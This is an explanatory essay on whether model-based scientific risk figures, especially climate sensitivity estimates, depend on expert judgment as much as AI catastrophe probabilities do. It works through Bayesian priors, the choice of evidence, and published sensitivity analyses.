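# Whether model-based scientific risk estimates also rest on expert judgment

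## The contrast between AI catastrophe estimates and scientific risk figures

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or a disaster of comparable size, by some date. People who work on AI often call it p(doom). Scientific risk figures, by contrast, are usually calculated by specialists from an explicit mathematical or simulation model with stated inputs. Climate scientists use such models to estimate how far the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, engineers to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, and epidemiologists to estimate how many people an outbreak would infect. Critics of AI catastrophe estimates say the scientific figures come from data and tested theory, while the AI figures are guesses. Whether this contrast holds depends on how much the scientific figures also rely on expert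 judgment, meaning choices or numbers that specialists supply because data and theory do not settle them.

The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026 through an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and added that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That comparison treats a p(doom) and a reactor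 risk as the same kind of number, which the critics deny they are.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's figure a hunch with a percent sign and contrasted it with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of safety data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, drew a contrast with epidemiologists, who during the COVID debates had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker renewed the criticism in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), attacking the blogger Scott Alexander's odds of extinction, which lie between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling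 them "moods with decimal points". Some people who offer such numbers concede part of this criticism. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, thought 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The fullest statement of the contrast came two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They found only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: by appealing to past observations, to a theory, or to the forecaster's own judgment.

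Most risk estimates are based on past observations. An insurer prices a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and statisticians call the chosen set of past cases a reference class. How well this works depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. A coin toss is the easiest case. Car accident estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on the records used, which is accurate enough for an insurer. The choice of reference class is much less clear for political events, and even less clear for extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans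 and whether people will lose control of it.

A trusted theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability estimate. They illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching methodically for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing he does not know is which bust. Among real extinction risks, they make an exception only for asteroid impact, where physics and a record of small impacts together yield a frequency for large ones. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. That requires a further assumption about how much computing a brain does, and the result does not cover loss of control.

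Forecasters who have neither past cases nor a theory rely on subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who appeals to judgment still needs evidence or theory, and has only avoided explaining the number. A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, but they calculate that habitually overstating rare risks would barely affect a forecaster's accuracy score.

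Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI forecasts would remain guesses even if credible models existed, because a forecaster must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can calculate that chance for itself. The same reasoning applies to a climate model or a reactor study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they quote on this point, includes poorly understood natural phenomena among the cases where doubt about a risk assessment often outweighs the other factors in it.

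Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is harder to refute than the slogans that followed it. They contrast AI risk with car insurance and asteroids, and do not claim that climate projections, reactor accident frequencies or epidemic forecasts are free of guesswork. The comparison with epidemiology is Gold's. They say that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, and that the lack of a reference class for AI is "a matter of degree, not kind". They largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, and do not object to AI forecasting as an academic activity or as help for private decisions.

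Their objection concerns public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that an unexplained number is not such a justification. They place the burden of proof on whoever asks for restrictions, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. A reader may disagree about who should bear that burden, but this is a view about legitimate government, and evidence about how climate scientists choose their priors will not overturn it.

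Some people who fear AI much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do accept much of this. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, disagrees with them about the danger but compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence so that everyone can accept its verdicts. Excluding evidence delays agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, which Cotra puts about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra thinks the evidence on AI risk will almost certainly never be as robust as the evidence on greenhouse gases or tobacco, but that a usable consensus may form anyway.

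### Probability and models in an everyday case

A homeowner finds a damp patch on the bedroom ceiling. Either the roof leaks or warm air is condensing on a cold spot. The homeowner can't repeat the situation many times to count how often the cause is a leak, but can still hold a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. Suppose the homeowner vaguely remembers the neighbours' troubles and, on that basis, puts the probability of a leak at 20 percent and condensation at 80 percent. These are the priors, the probabilities held before the evidence.

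Then it rains heavily overnight and the patch grows. The likelihood of each explanation is the probability of that evidence if the explanation is true. Suppose it is 90 percent for a roof leak and 30 percent for condensation, since wet nights are often cold. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one.

Probability of a leak = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

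The result, 43 percent, is the posterior. A more pessimistic owner who started at 50 percent would arrive at 75 percent after the same night of rain. A sensitivity test changes one assumption and recalculates to see how far the answer moves. Here it shows that the answer depends heavily on the prior.

Now a roofer runs a hose over the tiles and the patch darkens within the hour. Suppose this would happen 90 percent of the time with a leak and 1 percent of the time with condensation. The first owner's posterior rises to about 98.5 percent and the pessimist's to about 99.6 percent. Both priors are still in the calculation, but they now barely affect the result. Cotra describes the point of the scientific process in much the same way, as building up evidence until it overwhelms people's different priors. Gold's objection that AI catastrophe estimates consist mostly of priors and judgment is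 a complaint that nobody has run a comparable test.

The owner may doubt whether 30 percent was the right likelihood for condensation. This is parameter uncertainty, doubt about a value put into the model. A pipe in the loft may also be dripping, but the calculation includes only two causes, so it gives the pipe a probability of zero, and adjusting the other numbers won't reveal it. This is structural uncertainty, doubt about whether the model has the right form. Sensitivity tests handle parameter uncertainty well, but they reveal a structural mistake only if somebody has already thought of the alternative and included it in the model.

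If the owner doesn't know what prior to use, three surveyors might. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such numbers. The owner puts the same question to each surveyor separately, asks for a low, a middle and a high figure, and combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The resulting number has a documented origin but is still a judgment.

Finally, the bill for this sort of repair is usually low, but there is a small chance that the timbers have rotted and the whole roof must be replaced. Statisticians call the probability attached to such extreme outcomes the tail, and catastrophic risks lie there almost by definition. A surveyor who has seen hundreds of slipped tiles and one rotten roof knows the middle of the range of costs far better than the tail, because the most damaging cases are also the rarest.

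### Where judgment can enter a model

A scientific model may have thousands of lines of code, while the ceiling has one line of arithmetic, but a specialist's choice can still affect the model's result in six main places.

- Priors. An analyst who uses Bayes' rule has to start somewhere, and a prior meant to be neutral is also a choice.
- The choice of evidence. Someone decides which records, periods and past cases count, and how to correct the flawed ones. The choice of a reference class belongs here.
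- The form of the model. This covers the causes and processes that the modellers include, the equations that link them, and whatever they leave out (the pipe in the loft).
- Weights. When several models or lines of evidence disagree, someone has to settle how much each counts. Counting them equally is one more way of settling it.
- Elicited inputs. Where measurements are missing, specialists supply the number, as when reactor analysts need the chance that operators fail at a task during a rare emergency.
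- Extrapolation. Analysts carry a relationship observed under ordinary conditions out to conditions that nobody has observed.

AI catastrophe estimates can also come from models. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argued that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities behind them are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The calculation is explicit, and its result depends on how the analyst treats parameter uncertainty. Using a model therefore doesn't distinguish the scientific figures from the AI ones. If there is a difference, it lies in what constrains the model's inputs and form.

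### Three strengths of the reply

Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates can answer their critics by saying that scientists use judgment too. This reply can mean three things, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that every scientific estimate involves judgment. To support it, we only need to find a choice at some point on the list above for each figure examined. This version contradicts the view that scientific risk figures are pure readings of data, but it doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who themselves say that reference classes involve judgment.

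A stronger version of the claim is that expert judgment changes the headline figures and their tails. Evidence for this has to come from sensitivity tests, or from teams that start with the same data, make different defensible choices and publish different results, because an example of a choice doesn't show that it affected the estimate. The claim may hold in some fields but not others, and it may hold for the tail of an estimate even if the central value hardly changes.

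Evidence that AI catastrophe estimates and scientific risk figures both involve judgment does not establish the boldest claim, that the two do not differ in kind. The homeowner's 20 percent is part of the calculation both before and after the hose test, but it decides the answer only before the test. Evidence that judgment changes the scientific figures substantially would be stronger support, but it would still not show that measurements, physical laws and validation (checks of a model's output against observations not used to build it) place no constraints on those figures that AI estimates lack.

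Showing that scientific risk estimates also rest on expert judgment might not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much. They already place coin tosses, car accidents, political events and AI extinction on one spectrum, so they can grant that there is no difference in kind and still insist that AI lies too far along it for governments to act on the numbers. Their position would be harder to defend if governments relied on a scientific figure in which judgment played as large a part, and was as loosely constrained, as in an AI estimate. Even then, a reader could trust that figure less without trusting Hubinger's 10 percent any more.

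## How the choice of prior shapes the upper tail of climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, written S, is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Economists use estimates of S to calculate what emissions will cost, so the probability of very high values matters to policy. A 1979 report for the US National Research Council put S between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, repeated that range and put the chance that S lies within it at 66 percent or more (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, 2020).

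Researchers can't measure climate sensitivity directly, so they infer it from satellite data, warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Many combine this evidence with a prior, and climate scientists have argued since at least 2005 about how much of the upper tail comes from that prior.

### Why high values are hard to rule out

Extra carbon dioxide traps energy. Call the trapped flow F, in watts per square metre. The planet then warms by some amount T, and each degree of warming changes the net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere by λ, the feedback parameter. The net inflow N is therefore

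N = F + λT

In a stable climate λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more energy to space. Warming stops when inflow and outflow balance, so we set N to zero and solve for T. When F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, T is the climate sensitivity:

S = −F/λ

Scientists are fairly sure that F is about 4 watts per square metre. They are less sure of λ, because it is the sum of several feedbacks, including the response of clouds.

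Suppose the evidence puts λ at −1.25 ± 0.5. The central value gives an S of 3.2 K, while a λ of −1.75 gives 2.3 K and a λ of −0.75 gives 5.3 K. Equal errors in λ therefore lower S by 0.9 K in one direction and raise it by 2.1 K in the other. If the error were twice as large, S would range from 1.8 to 16 K. S grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so even a small probability that λ is close to zero gives S a long tail of very high values.

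The same relation makes it unclear what a neutral prior would be. An analyst who wants to favour no value might use a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. Compare the interval from 1 to 2 K with the interval from 10 to 20 K. The second is ten times as wide in S, so a prior uniform in S makes it ten times as probable. In terms of λ, the first interval runs from −4 to −2 and the second from −0.4 to −0.2, so a prior uniform in λ makes the first ten times as probable. In general, a probability density for λ becomes a density for S when we multiply it by the rate at which λ changes with S:

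p(S) = p(λ) × |dλ/dS| = p(λ) × F/S²

If p(λ) is constant, p(S) is proportional to 1/S² and falls steeply as S rises.

Suppose an analyst, before using any observations, is sure that S lies between 1 and 20 K. With a prior uniform in S, the probability that S exceeds 6 K is (20 − 6)/(20 − 1), or about 74 percent. With a prior uniform in λ, λ runs from −4 to −0.2, and values of S above 6 K correspond to λ between −0.67 and −0.2, so the probability is 0.47/3.8, or about 12 percent.

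### The dispute over the uniform prior

By the mid-2000s several teams had estimated S from observations, and many found a more than 5 percent chance that it exceeded 6 K. Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that these probabilities depend critically on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on the observations. They thought the purpose of the forecast could determine the choice of prior, which under their rule is uniform in the quantity being forecast. For forecasts of twenty-first-century warming, they estimated a range for S of 1.4 to 4.1 K with a median of 2.4 K, and called it objectively determined.

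For S itself, the rule gives a uniform prior, and Frame and colleagues used one from 0 to 20 K. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, a manuscript circulated in 2006, the climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected that this prior gives a 70 percent probability to values above 6 K and has an expected value of 10 K. Even a uniform prior that stops at 10 K gives a 40 percent probability to values above 6 K. They argued that these beliefs could not be called ignorance and did not resemble what climate scientists had written before the modern data arrived. Arrhenius's early estimate was about 5 K, and all the later model-based estimates they reviewed were clearly lower.

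Their manuscript also showed that the rule can contradict itself. Suppose an instrument reads 2 for a quantity X, with a standard error of 0.5. An analyst who wants to know X uses a prior uniform in X and finds a 2.3 percent probability that X exceeds 3. An analyst who wants to know X⁴ uses a prior uniform in X⁴ and finds a 7.8 percent probability that X⁴ exceeds 81. But X⁴ exceeds 81 exactly when X exceeds 3. A person who followed the rule in both cases would pay 0.97 for a ticket worth 1 if X is below 3 and 0.07 for a ticket worth 1 if X is above 3, and would therefore spend 1.04 to collect 1 whatever the value of X.

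The estimate also depends on where the analyst caps the prior. Forster and Gregory compared satellite measurements of the Earth's energy balance with temperature from year to year, and estimated the magnitude of λ at 2.3, with a standard error of 0.7. A value of zero, which would make S infinite, is only 3.3 standard errors away, so the likelihood of the data never falls below about half a percent of its peak, however high S goes. Under a uniform prior with no upper limit, these high values of S would have infinite total weight, so the analyst has to choose a cap. Annan and Hargreaves tried caps of 10, 20 and 50 K. If F is 3.7, the same observations give a 95th percentile for S of about 7, 12 and 34 K respectively.

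In a blog post, *once more into breech dear friends once* (2008), Annan reported that lowering the prior's cap from 20 K to 10 K can change the expected cost of climate change by a factor of more than two. Both caps appeared in the literature, and one team used both in consecutive papers.

Researchers had a reason to choose a uniform prior, because they already knew roughly what the data implied and a prior based on that knowledge would have counted the same evidence twice. Annan and Hargreaves agreed that double counting was a danger but thought an analyst could avoid it by taking the prior from people who had not seen the data. They took a prior from a survey of climate experts published in 1995 and updated it with Forster and Gregory's satellite analysis, published more than ten years later. The resulting 5 to 95 percent range for S was 1.2 to 3.6 K.

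They then repeated the calculation with a prior whose upper tail they had deliberately exaggerated. It gave a 15 percent probability to values above 6 K and 5 percent to values above 10 K, but the estimated range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2 K. To check that this prior did not prevent a high estimate, they invented data that pointed to a very high sensitivity, and the range moved to between 6.4 and 14.3 K. This is good evidence that data can correct a moderate prior, but choosing one is still a judgment.

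Journals rejected several versions of the argument before *Climatic Change* accepted one. Annan announced the acceptance in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009) and described the content as essentially unchanged. The paper, published in 2011, put the 95 percent upper limit for S close to 4 K and certainly well below 6 K. It also suggested that the IPCC might reasonably give a 95 percent probability to values below 4.5 K. The panel's 2007 report had said only that S was likely to be between 2 and 4.5 K.

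The climate scientist Judith Curry rejected both sides' numbers. In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), she argued that scientists know too little about S to justify any single probability distribution. The paper itself conceded that no prior can represent complete ignorance, and Curry thought analysts should use methods that can. One is Dempster-Shafer theory, which gives each proposition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability, with a wide gap between them where evidence is lacking. Such a method would show the disagreement between priors, but an economist who needs an expected cost would still have to pick a number from inside the gap.

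Part of the early tail may also have come from mishandled data. *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) examined the calculation by Frame and colleagues and found that priors uniform in the observed quantities (attributable warming and effective heat capacity) gave a 95 percent bound less than half as high as a prior uniform in S. It also disputed their claim that the data could not exclude high sensitivity combined with high heat uptake, arguing that the ocean would then have warmed more than the observations allow. If that is right, a better likelihood would have removed some of the tail under any prior.

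### Priors hidden in simpler calculations

Many estimates of S are published without a stated prior, but Annan and Hargreaves (2020) showed in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* that several of them contain an implicit one.

They illustrate the mistake with a stopwatch example. A man drops a stone from head height and a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. The error describes how readings scatter around the true time, which is a likelihood. To turn it into a probability for the true time, the colleague needs a prior, and here the known heights of adult men almost entirely determine the answer. Treating the true time as a bell curve centred on 0.60 seconds would instead imply a 16 percent chance that the fall took less than 0.35 seconds, and hence a 16 percent chance that the man is less than 60 centimetres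 tall. This amounts to using a uniform prior, which does little harm if the measurement is precise and a great deal if it is not.

Climate scientists did something similar when they estimated S from the last ice age. They drew a temperature change at random from one bell curve and a forcing from another, calculated S from the pair, repeated this many times and treated the results as a probability distribution. Annan and Hargreaves worked backwards to find the prior that would give the same answer. It was uniform in the temperature change and linked high values of S to low values of the forcing, although S is a general property of the climate and the forcing belongs to one particular period. They doubted that anyone would choose such a prior deliberately, and confirmed that they had not done so when they used the method themselves in 2006.

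They then recalculated S from three kinds of evidence, using priors they stated openly. Two were uniform, one in S and one in λ, and each ran from 0.37 to 10. The third was a half-Cauchy prior, with half its probability above 5 K and a tail that falls off slowly, as 1/S². The table gives the 5 to 95 percent ranges in kelvin.

| Evidence | Original method | Uniform in λ | Half-Cauchy | Uniform in S |
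|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–3.8 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 1.1–4.5 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 | 1.2–6.3 |
| Year-to-year satellite data | 1.1–3.2 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 | 1.2–6.9 |

The lower ends barely change in the second and third rows, while the upper ends roughly double. In the first row, the prior uniform in λ also halves the lower end, so both ends can depend heavily on the prior when the data are weak. The original methods often gave reasonable results. Forster and Gregory acknowledged that their satellite estimate assumed a prior uniform in λ. Its upper limit rises from 3.2 K to 6.9 K under a prior uniform in S, which most explicitly Bayesian estimates had used.

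A committee's range can also reflect an unstated prior. In *The perception of climate sensitivity*, Ikefuji and Magnus (2020) treated the IPCC's 2013 range as a posterior and solved Bayes' rule for the prior. Their data were fifteen studies that the panel had used. They concluded that the panel's scientists had started from a prior value between 3 and 4 K, with a high probability of disaster.

This result about the panel's judgment is fragile because it depends heavily on Ikefuji and Magnus's own judgment of how uncertain the combined data were. They had to assume this uncertainty because the fifteen studies disagree so much that combining them in the usual way would give a much narrower range than the panel's own, and in this kind of calculation no prior can make the posterior wider than the data. For one of the central values they considered, their formula gives a prior median of about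 3.3 K under the widest uncertainty they tried and about 5.3 K under the narrowest.

### Priors computed by a rule

Some statisticians hope to avoid personal choice by calculating the prior with a formula. The best-known formula is the Jeffreys prior, which makes the prior density of an unknown θ proportional to the square root of its Fisher information:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

The Fisher information I(θ) measures how well the data are expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. The prior is therefore higher where the measurement is more informative. The formula gives consistent results whether the analyst works in X or in X⁴, so it avoids the contradiction that Annan and Hargreaves found in the rule of Frame and colleagues.

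However, the analyst must choose a model of the measurement before calculating the Fisher information. If the data estimate λ directly, with an error of fixed size, the information is the same for every λ, and the formula gives a prior uniform in λ. Now suppose the data are a temperature change in a past climate whose forcing is known exactly, again with an error of fixed size. The temperature change is proportional to S, so the information is the same for every S, and the formula gives a prior uniform in S. The same rule therefore produces both rival priors, and in the earlier example the first puts 12 percent of the probability above 6 K while the second puts 74 percent there. An analyst who combines the two kinds of data gets a third prior, which depends on how precise each measurement is, even though the climate is the same.

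The researcher Nic Lewis used the Jeffreys prior and obtained climate sensitivity estimates at the low end of the published range, which led some readers to suspect the prior. When one of them asked the statistician Andrew Gelman for an opinion, Gelman replied in *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015) that there is no reason to think the Jeffreys prior is a good idea in any particular example. Gelman regards a prior as a model of the world, which an analyst must defend on its merits like any other part of the calculation. The likelihood also rests on modelling assumptions, so it deserves no special trust either.

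Annan and Hargreaves have a more practical objection to the formula, which gives no probability to possibilities that the observations can't detect. They think an analyst advising on real decisions shouldn't dismiss a danger just because instruments can't detect it. This matters most for the upper tail, where very different sensitivities correspond to almost the same λ and are therefore hard to distinguish using the data.

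### The tests in the 2020 assessment

The assessment by Sherwood and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out how much these choices matter when all the evidence is combined. The team of 25, which included Annan and Hargreaves, worked under the World Climate Research Programme and used three lines of evidence: process evidence from observations and detailed simulations of individual feedbacks, historical evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century, and palaeoclimate evidence from cold and warm periods in the distant past. For practical reasons, they defined S by the climate's behaviour in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, scaled to one doubling. In climate models, this "effective" sensitivity averages about 6 percent lower than the full equilibrium value.

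They divided λ into six feedbacks, such as those from clouds and from surface reflectivity, and gave each an independent uniform prior, which makes the prior on their total, λ, uniform as well. They set the priors for the other inputs, such as the forcing in past climates, by expert judgment. A computer then drew about 20 billion combinations from these priors. The posterior is the collection of these combinations, each weighted by how well it fitted the evidence. To get each weight, they multiplied the weights from the three lines of evidence, assuming that the errors in those lines were independent.

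Sherwood and colleagues reran the calculation with a prior uniform in S up to 20 K, and with parts of the evidence removed or altered. The table gives their results in kelvin.

| Calculation | Median | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, prior uniform in λ | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Prior uniform in S | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Uniform in λ, no process evidence | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
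| Uniform in S, no process evidence | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |
| Uniform in λ, no historical evidence | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Uniform in λ, no palaeoclimate evidence | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Uniform in λ, errors with fatter tails | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |

Sherwood and colleagues had physical reasons for preferring the baseline prior. A prior uniform in S makes very high sensitivities probable. S is very high only when λ is close to zero, so this prior must make the six feedbacks likely to sum to nearly zero. They could do so if each were tiny, but then the prior would make the best-established feedback, the extra heat that a warmer body radiates, extremely improbable. The team therefore built the uniform-S prior by assuming that the feedbacks tend to cancel, with a correlation of −0.83 between each feedback and the sum of the other five.

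An analyst with such a prior who learned something about ice would become more certain about clouds without any new evidence about clouds. Adding the feedbacks together could also reduce the uncertainty, when it would normally increase it. The authors knew of no evidence for such a link, and no reason to expect the feedbacks to cancel rather than reinforce one another. These reasons come from the physics of λ, which is a sounder basis for a prior than a wish to be neutral. They still leave room for disagreement, and the authors kept the uniform-S result within the bounds they considered plausible, 2.3 to 4.5 K for the 66 percent range and 2.0 to 5.7 K for the 5 to 95 percent range. They excluded the runs without process evidence because accepting them would mean discarding much of what scientists understand about how the climate works.

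With all the evidence included, changing the prior raises the 5th percentile of climate sensitivity (S) by 0.1 K, the median by 0.4 K and the 95th percentile by 1 K. Without the process evidence, the same change raises the 95th percentile by 1.7 K. The chance that S exceeds 4.5 K is 7 percent in the baseline and up to 18 percent in the plausible alternatives.

For the centre of the range, the evidence brings people with very different priors close together, much as the roofer's hose did in the homeowner's case. The upper tail still depends heavily on the prior, as the homeowner's answer did after the night of rain. Expert judgment therefore moves the headline figure modestly and its tail substantially, though far less than the gap between 12 and 74 percent would suggest, because measurements and physics have removed most of that gap.

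The tail in every row of the table also depends on a judgment about possible surprises in the evidence. Giving the errors fatter tails to allow for surprises barely widened the range, but that test assumes that surprises in different lines of evidence are unrelated. Sherwood and colleagues warn that the extreme tails may be sensitive to unknown factors and mathematical choices, and suggest that the 66 percent range may be safer to use. They add that anyone assessing the overall risk from climate change must still consider the upper tail.

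## How the choice of evidence and its interpretation moves climate sensitivity

Sherwood and colleagues tested their 2020 result mainly by changing the prior or dropping a whole line of evidence. Other specialists might have interpreted the same evidence differently. Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, examine how much that matters in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. They find "unavoidable subjective decisions" in choosing what counts as evidence, which model connects the evidence to S, and which priors to put on the model's parameters.

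### Two readings of the last ice age

About 21,000 years ago the planet was much colder than today, and its climate was close enough to balance that we can set N to zero. The energy equation then gives λ = −F/T, where T is the cooling and F is the forcing from larger ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas concentrations and other changes. Nobody measured either number at the time, so researchers reconstruct both from natural records, such as air trapped in ice, and from climate models.

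Sherwood and colleagues reviewed the literature and estimated the cooling at 5 K, with a 95 percent range of 3 to 7 K, and the forcing at −8.4 watts per square metre. In the same year, Jessica Tierney and colleagues published a new reconstruction with a cooling of 6.1 K, a much narrower range of 5.7 to 6.5 K, and a forcing of −6.8 watts per square metre. The central estimates give a λ of −1.7 for Sherwood's team and −1.1 for Tierney's. If F, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, is 4 watts per square metre, S is about 2.4 K on Sherwood's figures and 3.6 K on Tierney's.

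Marvel and Webb ran the full calculation on the assessment's figures and on Tierney's, using the same equation and prior (uniform in λ) for both. The 5 to 95 percent range for S was 1.17 to 3.69 K with the assessment's figures and 2.61 to 4.72 K with Tierney's. An analyst who relied only on the assessment's figures would think 4.5 K very unlikely, while one who relied only on Tierney's would think 2.5 K very unlikely.

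The two sets of figures don't deserve equal trust. Sherwood and colleagues drew on many studies, while Tierney's reconstruction is a single study, and Marvel and Webb warn that it may be too cold and its uncertainty range too narrow because it relied on one climate model. Analysts still have to decide how far to discount it. Marvel and Webb pooled the published estimates of ice-age cooling and showed that the result depends on such decisions. If the studies all measure the same quantity and differ only through random error, the pooled cooling has a 90 percent range of 4.5 to 4.8 K. If different methods can give systematically different answers, the range is 4.8 to 5.9 K. If the analyst also uses Tierney's result as the prior, it is 5.6 to 6.2 K.

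### Whether the past measures the same thing as the future

The simple equation also assumes that λ was the same in the ice age as it will be in a warmer world. Feedbacks may instead vary with the state of the climate. To allow for this, climate scientists add a term:

0 = F + λT + (α/2)T²

Here α is the change in feedback per degree. If α is 0.1, the feedback at 5 K of cooling differs by 0.5 from its present value. With the assessment's figures, the equation then gives a λ of −1.44 instead of −1.69, which raises S from about 2.4 to 2.8 K.

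There is now one equation for two unknowns, so the ice-age evidence can only narrow down combinations of λ and α. When Marvel and Webb gave both a uniform prior, the posterior put considerable weight on very large values of α and on positive values of λ, which would mean an unstable climate. The ice-age evidence constrains S only once a specialist has judged which values of α are plausible. Sherwood and colleagues had chosen 0.1 for α, with a standard error of 0.1, based on the published literature.

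The warming since the nineteenth century needs a correction too. How much energy the planet loses to space depends on where the sea surface warms as well as on how much, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. In the late twentieth century the eastern Pacific warmed slowly or even cooled, and low clouds there increased and reflected more sunlight. In most climate models the eastern Pacific eventually catches up, and if it does, the warming so far understates the feedbacks to come. Marvel and Webb find that without a correction for this effect, the most likely λ from the historical record is −1.53, which corresponds to an S of 2.6 K. With the assessment's correction, the same record gives −1.0, or 4 K. Marvel and Webb think the correction may be too large and its stated uncertainty too small, because it came from the sea-temperature dataset that gives the biggest pattern effect.

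With that correction, the historical record points to a λ of −1.0, while the ice age, without the α term, points to −1.7. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst still multiplies the two likelihoods. If two bathroom scales, each with a standard error of 2 kg, read 70 and 80 kg, multiplying their likelihoods gives 75 kg with a standard error of 1.4 kg, the same as if both had read 75. Most people would suspect that one scale was broken or that the scales had not weighed the same thing, but the disagreement does not increase the calculated error. In the climate calculation, the range can become narrower as the two likelihoods overlap less. Marvel and Webb call this the Twin Peaks problem.

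Including α allows for the possibility that the two lines of evidence measure different values of λ. It moves the ice-age likelihood closer to the historical one, so they overlap more. Marvel and Webb then compared how well the models with and without α account for the evidence. On the assessment's ice-age figures, the evidence favours the model with α by a ratio of 1.33, so an analyst who initially considered the two models equally likely would now give that model a probability of 57 percent. On Tierney's figures, the ratio is 0.93 and the probability is 48 percent. The data therefore barely distinguish between the models. An analyst with good independent reasons to think that both lines of evidence measure the same λ can accept the narrow range, but without such reasons the range is falsely precise.

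### Lewis's lower estimate and the replies

In 2022 Nic Lewis, the advocate of the Jeffreys prior, reworked the 2020 assessment using its own equations. He got a median S of 2.16 K, compared with the assessment's 3.1 K, and a 5 to 95 percent range of 1.55 to 3.2 K. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, attributed the drop to a selective use of evidence. They pointed above all to Lewis's smaller estimates of the pattern effect and of the cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight.

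Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, responded by breaking the drop into steps. The computed prior and a corrected method for calculating likelihoods together raised the median slightly, to 3.23 K. Revised inputs accounted for the whole reduction, and the table shows the median after each revision.

| Inputs revised, in order | Median S (K) |
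|---|---|
| None (new prior and corrected likelihoods only) | 3.23 |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide; ratio of equilibrium to effective sensitivity | 2.82 |
| Historical temperatures and forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.51 |
| Evidence from a warm period about 3 million years ago | 2.36 |
| Individual feedbacks, mainly from clouds | 2.19 |
| Historical aerosol cooling and pattern effect | 2.16 |

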